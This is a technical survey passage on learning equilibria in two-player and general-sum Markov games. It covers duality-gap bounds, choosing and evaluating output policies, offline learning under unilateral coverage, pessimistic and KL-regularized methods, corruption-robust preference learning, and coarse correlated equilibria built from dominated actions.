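For 10 steps, 20 features, 10 actions per player and $q_{\min}=1$, $C$ is about $10^{12}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an average gap of 1 then takes about $10^{12}$ rounds, or $10^{13}$ episodes, compared with 80 million episodes in OMNI-VI's bound for the same numbers of steps and features. The logarithm of $|\mathcal F|$ can also be large. A neural network with a million 32-bit parameters can represent up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ functions, so this factor could multiply the number of rounds by 22 million.

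The recommended bonus is just as conservative. In the same example, with the logarithm set to 50 and the term with $c_0$ left out, $\gamma_k$ is about 150,000. The bonus then stays at its cap of 20 until the data have covered a feature direction nearly 60 million times. While every bonus is at the cap, all pairs of actions get the same bonus, so it doesn't affect which ones the players choose. The theorem is best read as a proof that features can be learned this way with an amount of data that doesn't depend on the number of states, not as a guide to setting the parameters or deciding how long to train.

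### Choosing which policies to keep

The theorem bounds the average gap over all rounds. At least one round has a gap no larger than this average, but the theorem doesn't identify which one, and the last round may have a larger gap. Since gaps can't be negative, at most a tenth of the rounds have a gap above ten times the average.

One option is to keep the pair from the round with the narrowest width. In VI-ULCB and Nash-VI this is safe because the width itself bounds the gap. Here the five-part split gives a weaker statement:

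$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi^k,\nu^k)\le\bigl(\overline V_1^k-\underline V_1^k\bigr)+2H\iota_k+\frac{2H}{q_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{32\,dAB\,L}k}.$$

The last two terms can be large in early rounds, so a narrow width in those rounds may not imply a small gap. In the running example with $L=50$, the model-error term is still about 36 after a million rounds, which exceeds the largest possible gap of 20.

A simple remedy is to consider only the second half of training. In those rounds, the correction for CCE and model errors is at most about 1.4 times its final value. The narrowest width is at most the average width over the same rounds, which is at most twice the average over the whole run. The pair with the narrowest width in the second half therefore has a gap of the order that the theorem gives. The algorithm needs to store only the best candidate so far, and it returns a single pair of Markov policies.

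The other option is to draw a past round at random. For their one-player algorithm, Qiu and colleagues suggest returning a policy drawn uniformly from all the past ones. In a game, suppose that before every episode the maximizer draws a round and plays that round's $\pi^k$ throughout, while the minimizer makes its own draw and plays that round's $\nu^k$. Neither opponent sees the draw. The gap of the two mixtures is

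$$\begin{aligned}
&\max_{\pi'}\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^KV_1^{\pi',\nu^k}(s_1)-\min_{\nu'}\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^KV_1^{\pi^k,\nu'}(s_1)\\
&\qquad\le\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^KV_1^{\dagger,\nu^k}(s_1)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^KV_1^{\pi^k,\dagger}(s_1)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\mathrm{Gap}(\pi^k,\nu^k).
\end{aligned}$$

As with certified policies, the inequality holds because a single reply to the whole mixture can't beat the average of separate best responses. This is true even if the reply depends on the episode's history, since each past policy is Markov and no history-dependent reply beats the Markov best response to it. The average bound therefore applies to the mixture without any need to identify which rounds were good.

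A new pair must be drawn for every episode. If one pair is drawn and used in every episode, an opponent can learn to exploit it. That pair's expected gap is still at most the average, but its actual gap could be larger. By this argument, a 90% chance that a single drawn pair has a gap below $\varepsilon$ requires an average gap of $\varepsilon/10$, which takes about 100 times as many rounds.

As with certified policies, storage grows with the length of training, and the mixture includes poor policies from early rounds. Drawing only from the second half of training removes the early policies and at most doubles the bound. The mixture is the simplest choice if the algorithm's assumptions hold and there is enough storage. In most applications a single pair of policies is more convenient, and measuring the gaps of a few candidates is better than relying on the widths.

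### Measuring the gap

If the game is known and small enough, the two best-response recursions give the exact gap. Each recursion takes about $HS^2AB$ multiplications. With 100 states, 10 actions per player and 10 steps, this is 10 million, which takes a computer well under a second. The gap of a random mixture is harder to compute because an opponent can learn about the hidden draw during the episode, but the average of the individual gaps is an upper bound on it.

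In a larger game one has to train an opponent instead. Let $\hat\pi$ be a policy trained against $\nu$, and $\hat\nu$ one trained against $\pi$. Neither can do better than a true best response, so

$$V_1^{\hat\pi,\nu}(s_1)-V_1^{\pi,\hat\nu}(s_1)\le\mathrm{Gap}(\pi,\nu).$$

A large result proves that the policies are exploitable. A small one might only mean that the training failed.

The minimizer's policy in the earlier best-response example shows how misleading this can be. A best response wins 9/16 against it, but an opponent that has learned to look only at the immediate reward wins 5/16, less than the game's value of 1/3. Tested against that opponent, the policy would seem slightly better than perfect play.

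The measurement is more useful if one trains several opponents with different methods and reports the strongest. The candidates should include the policies $\pi$ and $\nu$, because then the true payoffs of the best candidates can't give a negative result. One should also choose the strongest opponents on one set of episodes and measure their payoffs on another, since the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

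The precision of the measured gap also depends on the number of test episodes. If total rewards lie between −10 and 10, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of ±0.27 on each average after 10,000 episodes, with 95% confidence, so a measured gap of 0.1 would be compatible with a true gap of zero.

### Published measurements

The experiments of Qiu and colleagues don't test their theorem for games, because they used single-player Atari games, which have no opponent and therefore no CCE to compute or duality gap to measure. The researchers added a bonus to SPR, an existing method that learns features by predicting the features of future states. Their version uses no substitute states, takes its features from the last layer of the value network, and sets $\gamma_k=1$. Across 26 games, with 100,000 steps of interaction in each and 10 random seeds, it had a higher average score than SPR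 alone, with clear gains in games such as Freeway and Frostbite. That is evidence that a bonus based on learned features can help exploration.

*Simultaneous AlphaZero* does measure gaps. Its algorithm combines a neural network with tree search and solves a matrix game at every position in the tree. One of its test games is Dubins Tag, in which an attacker steers towards a circular goal and a defender tries to intercept it. In the first version of the paper, from December 2025, the defender did better against a best-responding opponent as training went on, while the attacker's result stayed about the same. Searching longer before each move made the policies less exploitable in both Dubins Tag and a second game, in which one satellite tries to keep another in view.

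A revised version reports results for a Dubins Tag game shortened to five steps. A search that started from scratch had an average gap of 0.251. Starting with accurate information from a related game reduced it by 40%, to 0.150, in 32 paired trials. When the transferred information had errors of 0.2, starting from scratch was better.

For the full games, the revised paper reports only how three solvers scored against each other. These scores still say something about the gap, because each solver can serve as an opponent for the others. For each solver, take the best score that any of the three achieved against its minimizing policy, and subtract the worst score that its maximizing policy received. The result estimates a lower bound on its gap:

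| Solver | Dubins Tag | Satellite game |
|---|---|---|
| Search without a trained network | 1.23 | 6.2 |
| Search with learned values | 0.11 | 1.5 |
| Search with learned values and transferred information | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The untrained search is clearly exploitable. The 0.01 in the last row is much weaker evidence, because nobody trained an opponent to beat that solver. In the satellite game, the 0.5 is smaller than the combined standard error of about 0.6 for the two scores used to calculate it. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind, so the standard errors don't include differences between training runs.

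*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, from September 2026, directly measures how far learned values are from the true values. It uses games that perfect solvers can handle, including Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, in which players take turns and nothing is random. The study compares AlphaZero with a simpler method that updates each position's value by looking one move ahead. In both Connect Four and Hex, the simpler method's values were closer to the true ones at every search budget tested for AlphaZero. The study shows these errors only in graphs.

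More accurate value estimates didn't always lead to stronger play. With wins counted as 1 and losses as −1, the simpler method scored $0.38\pm0.09$ per game against the strongest AlphaZero version in Hex, but $-0.09\pm0.04$ in Connect Four. The average error isn't enough to tell whether a policy is safe. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1 and every estimate is off by less than 1/2, the player never ranks a worse move above a better one, so it plays perfectly. Safety depends on how often errors of 1/2 or more occur and whether an opponent can steer play towards them.

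The study also played each program against the perfect solver and counted the games in which the program got a worse result than the opening position allowed. This count can still underestimate how exploitable a program is. A perfect player makes moves that are correct against any opponent, while a best response steers the game toward positions that this particular program misplays. The Hex solver plays arbitrarily once all its moves lose, so a program in a winning position may face weak play. The Connect Four solver is a harder test because it delays a loss as long as it can.

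## Learning from a fixed record of past play

The algorithms so far resolve uncertainty by playing more games, which is impossible for a learner that has only a log of old games. In this setting, usually called offline learning, the learner receives $n$ recorded episodes and must return a pair of policies with a small duality gap.

With one player, the record only has to cover an optimal policy, because the learner can avoid everything else. In a two-player game, the opponent can steer play towards situations the record doesn't contain.

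### A record of equilibrium play is not enough

Here are two single-round games:

| | Minimizer plays 1 | Minimizer plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer plays 1 | 0.5 in both games | 1 in game I, 0 in game II |
| Maximizer plays 2 | 0 in game I, 1 in game II | 0.5 in both games |

In game I, action 1 is better for each player whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is (1,1). In game II, the only equilibrium is (2,2).

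Suppose the record contains only (1,1) and (2,2). It includes the equilibrium of either game, but every recorded payoff is 0.5, so the learner can't tell which game produced it. Let the learner's maximizer play action 1 with probability $p$ and its minimizer play action 1 with probability $q$. In game I, a best response earns $1-q/2$ against the minimizer and holds the maximizer to $p/2$. The same calculation for game II gives

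$$\mathrm{Gap}_{\mathrm I}=1-\frac{p+q}2,\qquad\mathrm{Gap}_{\mathrm{II}}=\frac{p+q}2.$$

The two gaps add up to 1, so every output has a gap of at least 0.5 in one of the games, however long the record is.

### Unilateral coverage

The record lacks the payoffs that follow when one player alone departs from the equilibrium. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, made coverage of such departures the central condition for offline learning. For some Nash equilibrium $(\pi^\star,\nu^\star)$, the record must cover $(\pi^\star,\nu)$ for every $\nu$ and $(\pi,\nu^\star)$ for every $\pi$. It covers a pair of policies if every combination of state and actions they could produce at each step has a positive probability of appearing in the record at that step. In game I, the record must therefore cover (1,1), (1,2) and (2,1). It does not need (2,2), because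 both players would have to depart from the equilibrium to reach it.

How well the record covers these deviations also matters. Let $d_h^{\pi,\nu}(s,a,b)$ be the probability that $\pi$ and $\nu$ produce $(s,a,b)$ at step $h$, and let $\rho_h(s,a,b)$ be its probability in the recorded play. The coverage coefficient is

$$C^\star=\min_{(\pi^\star,\nu^\star)}\;\max_{h,s,a,b,\pi,\nu}\;\max\left\{\frac{d_h^{\pi^\star,\nu}(s,a,b)}{\rho_h(s,a,b)},\;\frac{d_h^{\pi,\nu^\star}(s,a,b)}{\rho_h(s,a,b)}\right\}.$$

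In game I, $C^\star$ is 3 if the three necessary pairs appear equally often, and 100 if each deviation appears in only 1% of rounds. The coefficient is always at least $\max(A,B)$, because a deviating player can choose any of its actions in the first state.

Sometimes equilibrium play provides this coverage. In the two-step game from the earlier sections, both players randomize over both actions at the start and at X, so their play includes every deviation there. If they also choose their actions by coin toss in the all-zero state, $C^\star$ is only 3. Coverage fails when the equilibrium leaves some actions out.

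Cui and Du also proved that no weaker coverage condition is enough for every game. They use two games that agree on three of the four action pairs, where the payoff is 0.25 for (1,1), 0.5 for (1,2) and 0.75 for (2,2). The fourth pair, (2,1), is missing from the record. Its payoff is 0 in one game and 1 in the other, which moves the equilibrium from (1,1) to (2,2). The record lacks only one deviation from the equilibrium in each game, yet every algorithm has a gap of at least 0.25 in one of them.

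### Pessimistic estimates

Optimistic estimates make sense only for players who can go on to try uncertain actions. With a fixed record, players need pessimistic ones. In Cui and Du's algorithm, Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration, the maximizer therefore uses the lower estimate and the minimizer uses the upper one:

1. Split the record into $H$ equal parts, one for each step, so that the estimates for different steps use separate data.
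2. Working backwards from the last step, estimate the payoffs of every pair of actions from the recorded rewards, the observed transitions and the values at the next step.
3. Subtract a bonus of about $\sqrt{H^2L/N}$ to get $\underline Q_h$ and add it to get $\overline Q_h$, where $N$ is the number of observations and $L$ is a logarithmic factor. Cap both at the smallest and largest possible totals.
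4. Solve $\underline Q_h$ and $\overline Q_h$ as two separate zero-sum games, and use their values as $\underline V_h$ and $\overline V_h$.
5. Return the maximizer's policy from the lower games and the minimizer's policy from the upper games.

Solving the two matrices separately is safe when learning from a fixed record of play, although it was a mistake for an exploring algorithm. Any payoff that the maximizer can guarantee under the lower estimates, it can also guarantee in the true game. The algorithm can solve each matrix with the linear program for a zero-sum game, so it doesn't have to compute a CCE.

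With a long diagonal record from game I or II, the lower and upper matrices are close to

$$\underline Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad\overline Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&1\\1&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both players choose each of their two actions with equal probability. The maximizer is guaranteed at least 0.25 and the minimizer concedes at most 0.75, so the algorithm reports a gap of at most 0.5. No algorithm can do better with this record. If the record instead contains (1,1), (1,2) and (2,1) from game I, both guarantees approach 0.5 and the players choose (1,1), even though the record doesn't contain (2,2).

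The proof shows why the algorithm needs exactly this kind of coverage. Let $\pi$ be the maximizer's output and $\underline\nu$ the minimizer's policy in the lower games. If the bonuses cover the estimation errors, then

$$V_1^\star-V_1^{\pi,\dagger}\;\le\;V_1^\star-\underline V_1\;\le\;V_1^{\pi^\star,\underline\nu}-\underline V_1\;\le\;2\,\mathbb E_{\pi^\star,\underline\nu}\left[\sum_{h=1}^H\text{bonus}_h\right],$$

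with every value taken at $s_1$. The first inequality holds because $\pi$ guarantees at least $\underline V_1$, and the second because $\pi^\star$ guarantees at least $V_1^\star$. For the third, $\pi$ is a best response to $\underline\nu$ in the lower games, so $\pi^\star$ would do no better there, and the lower estimates are at most two bonuses below the true payoffs at each step. Only the bonuses for play between $\pi^\star$ and $\underline\nu$ remain, and in that play one side follows the equilibrium.

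If such play produces $(s,a,b)$ with probability $d$, the part of the record for that step contains it about $nd/(C^\star H)$ times or more. Ignoring logarithms, the expected bonus at one step is therefore at most of order

$$\sum_{s,a,b}d\,\sqrt{\frac{C^\star H^3}{nd}}=\sqrt{\frac{C^\star H^3}n}\sum_{s,a,b}\sqrt d\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{C^\star SABH^3}n}.$$

Adding up $H$ steps gives $\sqrt{C^\star SABH^5/n}$. Cui and Du remove two factors of $H$ under the root by splitting off a reference value and using the observed variance, as ME-Nash-QL and Nash-VI do. Their final bound on the duality gap is

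$$\sqrt{\frac{C^\star SABH^3}n}\qquad\text{for }n\ge C^\star SABH^4.$$

Reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$ thus takes about $C^\star H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which is $C^\star$ times the main term in the bound for Nash-VI. With 100 states, 10 actions per player, 10 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is $10^9C^\star$ episodes, or at least $10^{10}$ because $C^\star$ can't be below 10.

Calculating $C^\star$ requires knowing the equilibrium, but the algorithm runs without $C^\star$. If the bonuses are valid, the difference $\overline V_1(s_1)-\underline V_1(s_1)$ bounds the gap of the returned policies, so a user can run the algorithm and judge from this bound whether the record was good enough.

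### Sharper bounds and weaker coverage

The factor $AB$ comes from putting a separate bonus on every pair of actions. Suppose we want the average of $m$ quantities and have $n/m$ observations of each. A safe estimate of each one is too low by about $\sqrt{m/n}$, and so is the average of these estimates. If we pool the data and estimate the average directly, we need to subtract only $1/\sqrt n$.

Cui and Du (2022), in *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus*, apply this idea to policies. They put one bonus on the average payoff of a whole mixed choice, which replaces $AB$ by $A+B$ in the amount of data needed. With 100 actions per player, this reduces the data by a factor of 50. The bonus is convex but not linear in the probabilities, so the usual linear program no longer works, but standard optimization methods still solve the problem efficiently.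 If the user knows that a good policy belongs to a small set, the amount of data depends on the logarithm of the set's size instead of on $A+B$.

*Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Bai and Jiang, 2023) addresses games too large for tables. Its method starts with a set of candidate policies and a class of possible value functions. For each candidate, it keeps the functions consistent with the record, then subtracts the candidate's lowest plausible value from the highest plausible value of any deviation. It chooses the candidate with the smallest difference. The same method handles Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. The function class must contain a function that nearly satisfies the Bellman equation for each relevant policy, and it must be nearly closed under Bellman updates. The guarantee covers only how much data is needed, since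 checking every candidate is impractical in a large game.

This method can succeed without full unilateral coverage. In its error bound, poor coverage of a deviation matters less when the deviation could gain little. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the record shows that the maximizer gets 1 from action 1 whatever the minimizer does. The record lacks unilateral coverage because it contains nothing about action 2. But no payoff could make action 2 better, so the learner can safely choose action 1. In the worst case, as in the two-game example above, the method's weaker condition is the same as unilateral coverage.

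### What self-play logs contain

Logs from well-trained players can be poor training data. Suppose two players follow a deterministic equilibrium, except that each picks one of its 10 actions uniformly at random 10% of the time. Each player then makes any particular deviation with 1% probability at each step. If a player can reach some state only by making three particular deviations in a row while its opponent keeps to the equilibrium, that state appears in about one episode in a million, so $C^\star$ is at least about a million.

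In a better log, one player would follow the equilibrium while the other acted at random for the whole episode, and the players would swap roles in half the episodes. The same state would then appear about once in 2,000 episodes.

A log of CCE play may contain no useful deviations. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, one CCE always produces a tie, so its log contains no information about which action beats which. Unilateral coverage would require the log to include all nine action pairs, because both players randomize over all three actions in the Nash equilibrium.

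For anyone reusing self-play data, the early games are therefore worth keeping as well as the final ones. Algorithms such as Nash-VI are designed to play pairs with uncertain payoffs, so their full training logs are likely to be much more useful than games between the finished policies. But the policies in such a log changed in response to earlier results, while most of the theorems assume independent episodes. Zhang and colleagues note that their analysis extends to adaptive data if one measures coverage on the recorded data themselves.

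### Copying equilibrium players

Some records contain the players' actions but no rewards. If the players were experts who followed a Nash equilibrium, the obvious method is behavior cloning, which copies how often they chose each action in each state. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (October 2025) shows when this works.

The study uses a game with three states. In the first, the minimizer chooses between a safe state that pays 0 and a state where the players play a matching game that favours the maximizer. An expert minimizer always chooses the safe state, so the record contains no play from the matching game.

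Suppose that in this game the maximizer earns 1 for a match and loses 0.5 for a mismatch. An expert tosses a fair coin and earns 0.25 on average. A cloned maximizer has no recorded moves to copy in the matching game. If it always plays action 1, the minimizer's best response is to enter the matching game and win 0.5, although entering would be a mistake against the expert. Tossing a fair coin in unfamiliar states would work here, but the proof uses versions of the matching game with different payoffs, so no default strategy is safe in all of them.

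The coverage measure $C_{\max}$ compares how often the record visits each state with how often a deviating player could reach it while the other expert keeps to the equilibrium. It includes every deviation that is a best response to some policy, even if that deviation does poorly against the expert. Any method that learns only from the record needs at least order $C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ samples, and behavior cloning needs at most about $H^4S\max(A,B)\,C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$. If $C_{\max}$ is infinite, every such method has an expected gap of at least $(H-1)/60$ in some game, even with unlimited data.

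An algorithm can avoid this problem by asking the experts what they would do in states that the record doesn't contain. The study's algorithm, MAIL-WARM, first lets one expert play its usual policy while it trains the other player to reach each state in turn. It then records the expert's actions along these routes and clones them. This takes about $H^7S^3\max(A,B)^3/\varepsilon^2$ queries, regardless of the record's coverage. An earlier algorithm, MURMAIL, needed a number of queries proportional to $1/\varepsilon^8$. With 100 states, 10 actions per player and 10 steps, MAIL-WARM has a better bound than cloning only when $C_{\max}$ is above about 30,000. It also has to play new games with the experts, so it can't be used when only the record is available.

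The experiments used a 3×3 grid on which two players race to a goal. The first to arrive earns 1 and the other loses 1. The researchers computed the experts' policies with an equilibrium solver and repeated each test with 10 random seeds. The clones' gap stayed roughly constant as the data increased. It was smaller when the experts mixed several equilibria, which took them through more states, but it still didn't shrink with more data. The gaps of both interactive algorithms fell, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries than MURMAIL.

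### Staying close to a reference policy

Three papers from April and May 2026 replace pessimistic estimates with a penalty for moving away from a known reference policy. The penalty is $1/\eta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}(a)},$$

so a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. A player's best response is then to choose each action with probability proportional to $\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{\eta u(a)}$, where $u(a)$ is its expected payoff. Suppose the reference policy plays action 1 with probability 0.9 and action 2 with probability 0.1, and the estimated payoffs are 0.5 and 1. With $\eta=2$, the probability of action 2 rises only to 0.23, so an overestimate of its payoff does limited harm. With $\eta=20$, the player would choose action 2 almost every time.

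Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, study one-step zero-sum games. They estimate the payoffs by least squares, without a bonus, and solve the penalized game. Under unilateral coverage, the duality gap of that game shrinks like $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for earlier pessimistic methods.

The rate is faster because the best response changes smoothly with the payoff estimates. If each estimate is off by at most $\delta$, the exponents change by at most $\eta\delta$. The KL divergence between the estimated and true best responses is then at most $(\eta\delta)^2/2$, and the player loses exactly $1/\eta$ times this divergence, or at most $\eta\delta^2/2$. With $\eta=2$ and $\delta=0.1$, the loss is at most 0.01. Without the penalty, the same errors could make a player choose an action that is 0.2 worse than the best one. Since $\delta$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the bound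 on the loss shrinks like $1/n$.

*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to games with many steps. One version solves the penalized game exactly at each state, working backwards from the last step. Its stated error bound is of order $\eta H^5C/n$, where $C$ measures unilateral coverage. The other version replaces the exact solution with $T$ rounds of self-play on the estimated payoffs and keeps the policies from the last round, which adds an error of order $\eta H^4/\sqrt T$.

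However, their theorem has a condition that rearranges to

$$\eta+\log\frac1\alpha\;\le\;\frac1{4H^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the smallest positive probability in the reference policy. If that policy randomizes anywhere, $\alpha$ is at most 1/2 and the logarithm is at least 0.69, but the right side is never above 0.25. The condition can hold only for a reference policy that never randomizes. The penalty then rules out every other action, so the players have nothing left to choose. The theorem as stated therefore gives no useful rate for longer games, although a different proof might.

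Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, return to one-step games but give each player a separate reward. They obtain a rate of $1/n$ for a Nash equilibrium but only $1/\sqrt n$ for a CCE. Calculating how much a player could gain by deviating requires estimating the payoffs of its best response and its current policy. In a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game, the best response and the current policy are the same and face the same independent opponents, so the main errors cancel and only squared errors remain. In a CCE, the players' current actions are correlated but a deviating player's actions are not correlated with the others', so the errors are averages over different pairs of actions and don't cancel.

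Players can compute a CCE by repeated play, with an extra error of order $\eta\log T/T$ after $T$ rounds, whereas the Nash result assumes a solver for a PPAD-hard problem. Outside zero-sum games, the choice is thus between using less data and using less computation.

Chen and Zhang also change the coverage condition. The record must include each player's deviations from the reference policy instead of from an unknown equilibrium, so one can check the condition in advance. However, their Nash bound contains the factor $e^{2\eta}$ for two players, which is about 7 for $\eta=1$ and about 500 million for $\eta=10$.

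All three results concern the penalized game. In a one-step game with a uniform reference policy over 10 actions, removing the penalty can increase the duality gap by up to $2\ln10/\eta\approx4.6/\eta$. Making this difference smaller than 0.1 requires $\eta$ of at least 46, and $e^{2\eta}$ is then about $10^{40}$. The faster rate is most useful when staying near the reference policy is part of the goal, as in fine-tuning a language model on human preferences. If the goal is an unexploitable policy for the original game, the guarantee for pessimistic estimates is more relevant.

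### Learning from corrupted preferences

A record may also contain human judgments in place of rewards. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) use pairs of recorded episodes, with a label for each player showing which episode that player prefers. They assume that a player prefers the first episode with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is the player's total reward in the first episode minus that in the second. They also assume that rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features. An attacker who can see all the data may change a fraction $\kappa$ of the comparisons in any way.

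Their algorithm for a CCE has three stages:

1. Fit each player's rewards to half of the data with a method that tolerates corrupted comparisons, and keep a set of rewards that fit nearly as well.
2. Take $T_1$ steps through this set towards rewards that make deviations more profitable.
3. With the other half of the data, work backwards through the game. At each state, use an upper estimate for a deviating player and a lower estimate for the joint policy, then find an approximate CCE through $T_2$ rounds of repeated play.

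The second stage requires the gradient of the gap at a Nash equilibrium, which is unknown. The algorithm instead uses the difference between the average features of the two groups of recorded episodes, on the grounds that the data cover the equilibrium and its deviations.

The researchers first give two algorithms for a Nash equilibrium, but these estimate the gap of every possible policy, which is not feasible. Replacing Nash with a CCE lets the learner solve one state at a time, and the running time becomes quasi-polynomial. With $m$ comparisons and a fixed number of players, the bounds depend on the data as follows:

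| Goal | Coverage | Error from corruption | Error from limited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | All feature directions | Nearly proportional to $\kappa$ | $1/\sqrt m$ |
| Nash | Unilateral | $\sqrt\kappa$ | $1/\sqrt m$ |
| CCE | Unilateral | $\sqrt\kappa$ | $1/\sqrt m$ |

The two algorithms for unilateral coverage have another error that shrinks as $T_1$ grows, and the one that learns a CCE also has an error proportional to $1/T_2$. The corruption error doesn't shrink with more data, because the attacker can corrupt the same fraction of a larger record. Whether $\sqrt\kappa$ is the best possible rate under unilateral coverage remains open.

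In a zero-sum game, using a CCE instead of a Nash equilibrium does not reduce accuracy, because the two players' gains from deviating add up to the duality gap of the marginals.

The bounds are large, however. For two players, 10 steps and 20 features, the corruption term is about $6{,}000\sqrt\kappa$, leaving out constants, logarithms and the coverage coefficients. With 1% of the comparisons corrupted it is about 600, while a player's total reward has a range of only about 90. The term falls to a tenth of that range only if the attacker changes no more than about two comparisons in a million. For two players, the running time also contains the term $(2d)^{\log(1/\kappa)}$, which is about $10^{21}$ when two comparisons in a million are corrupted, if the logarithm is natural. Nika and colleagues leave experiments to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the algorithm does better in practice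 than these bounds suggest.

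## Games that are not zero-sum

In a zero-sum game, the marginals of a CCE form a Nash equilibrium. The proof needs one player's gain to be the other's loss. From here on, each player has a reward of its own and wants it to be large. In the game known as Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different ones:

| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
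| Player 1: Bach | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose the players flip one fair coin to decide whether they both go to Bach or both go to Stravinsky. Each player's expected payoff is 3/2. A player who ignores the coin and always goes to their favourite concert meets the other player half the time and has an expected payoff of 1, so this is an exact CCE.

If each player instead tosses a separate coin, they meet only half the time, and each expects a payoff of 3/4. Always going to the favourite concert is worth 1 against a partner who tosses a coin, so each player can gain 1/4 by deviating. If they play the game ten times in a row, the joint policy is worth 15 to each player, while playing its marginals independently is worth 7.5, and each player can gain 2.5 by deviating. More training doesn't remove this gain, because the CCE was already exact.

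The zero-sum proof fails because each player now has its own payoff, and the CCE inequalities bound it only from below:

$$\sum_{a,b}\sigma(a,b)\,u_1(a,b)\;\ge\;\max_{a'}\sum_b\nu(b)\,u_1(a',b)\;\ge\;v_1,$$

where $v_1$ is the most that player 1 can guarantee against any opponent. A CCE therefore still pays each player at least what it could secure alone, which is 2/3 in this game.

The players' gains from deviating also don't fully measure how well the marginals perform. If both concerts gave each player a payoff of 1, two separate coin tosses would be a Nash equilibrium, but they would still reduce each player's payoff from 1 to 1/2. Anyone who deploys marginal policies separately in a general-sum game should measure the policies' rewards as well as the gains from deviating.

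### No single value to aim for

Bach or Stravinsky has three Nash equilibria. Both players can go to Bach, which gives payoffs (2, 1), or both to Stravinsky, which gives (1, 2). They can also randomize independently, each choosing its favourite with probability 2/3, which gives each an expected payoff of only 2/3. The players' payoffs therefore depend on the equilibrium, whereas every equilibrium of a zero-sum game has the same value $V^\star$.

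Player 1's payoff in a CCE can be anything from 2/3 to 2. A linear program without an objective could return any of these equilibria, and two correct learning runs could end with very different rewards. A reward of 1 might come from an exact equilibrium or from a policy that is far from equilibrium.

In games that are not zero-sum, the range of equilibrium payoffs can be almost arbitrary. Lehrer, Solan and Viossat (2007), in *Equilibrium payoffs in finite games*, proved that any finite union of rectangles in the plane, some of which may be single points, is the set of Nash payoff pairs of some two-player game. They also showed that, for any convex polygon containing those rectangles, some game has the same Nash payoffs and has the whole polygon as its set of correlated equilibrium payoffs. We can therefore infer little from a game's Nash payoffs about how much correlation could add. The game's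 CCE payoffs include the whole polygon and may extend beyond it.

### Equilibria made entirely of bad actions

An action is strictly dominated if some other choice gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. In a zero-sum game, a CCE never includes such an action, because each player's marginal strategy is a best response to the other's. In a general-sum game, a CCE can put all its probability on strictly dominated actions.

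Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, start from a game in which two players want to coordinate on A or B. They give each action an inferior copy that coordinates just as well but costs a little extra. *Coarse correlated equilibrium is too lax* (2024) writes out a version with numbers. Actions 2 and 4 are the inferior copies of 1 and 3, and the game is symmetric, so one player's payoffs are enough:

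| Own action | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 | Other plays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

Action 1 always gives a payoff 1 higher than action 2, and action 3 always gives 1 more than action 4. Yet playing (2,2) or (4,4) with probability 1/2 each is a CCE. A player who follows it gets 2. A player who commits to action 1 gets 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 3/2, and committing to action 3 gives the same average. The player loses more by failing to coordinate than they gain from the better action. This is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who saw the recommendation first would replace 2 with 1 and 4 with 3 and gain 1 every time.

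Reducing the tolerance $\iota$ doesn't exclude this outcome, because every deviation loses at least 1/2. Requiring low regret doesn't exclude it either. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) construct algorithms that have low regret and still converge to a CCE made only of strictly dominated actions. A simple example in this game has both players alternate in step between actions 2 and 4, with each player switching to multiplicative weights if its total regret ever exceeds 1. In self-play neither player switches, because total regret is 1 after the first round and never higher.

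Ordinary learning rules usually avoid the problem. Multiplicative weights reduces the weight on action 2 relative to action 1 in every round. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.04, action 2's weight is below 1% of action 1's after 500 rounds. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that players stop using strictly dominated actions under a broad class of rules, including regret matching, which chooses actions in proportion to their regret. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) gives a related result for "mean-based" learners, which rarely choose an action whose average past payoff is clearly below the best. If their play converges, the limit is a CCE that contains no action weakly dominated against the actions the opponent actually uses.

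Eliminating dominated actions can make other actions dominated. Actions that survive every round of elimination are called rationalizable. Exact correlated equilibria use only rationalizable actions, but Wang, Kong and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* that approximate ones may not. In some games with $A$ actions per player, an approximate correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of actions that elimination would remove, unless its tolerance is of order $2^{-A}$, which is about one in a million for 20 actions.

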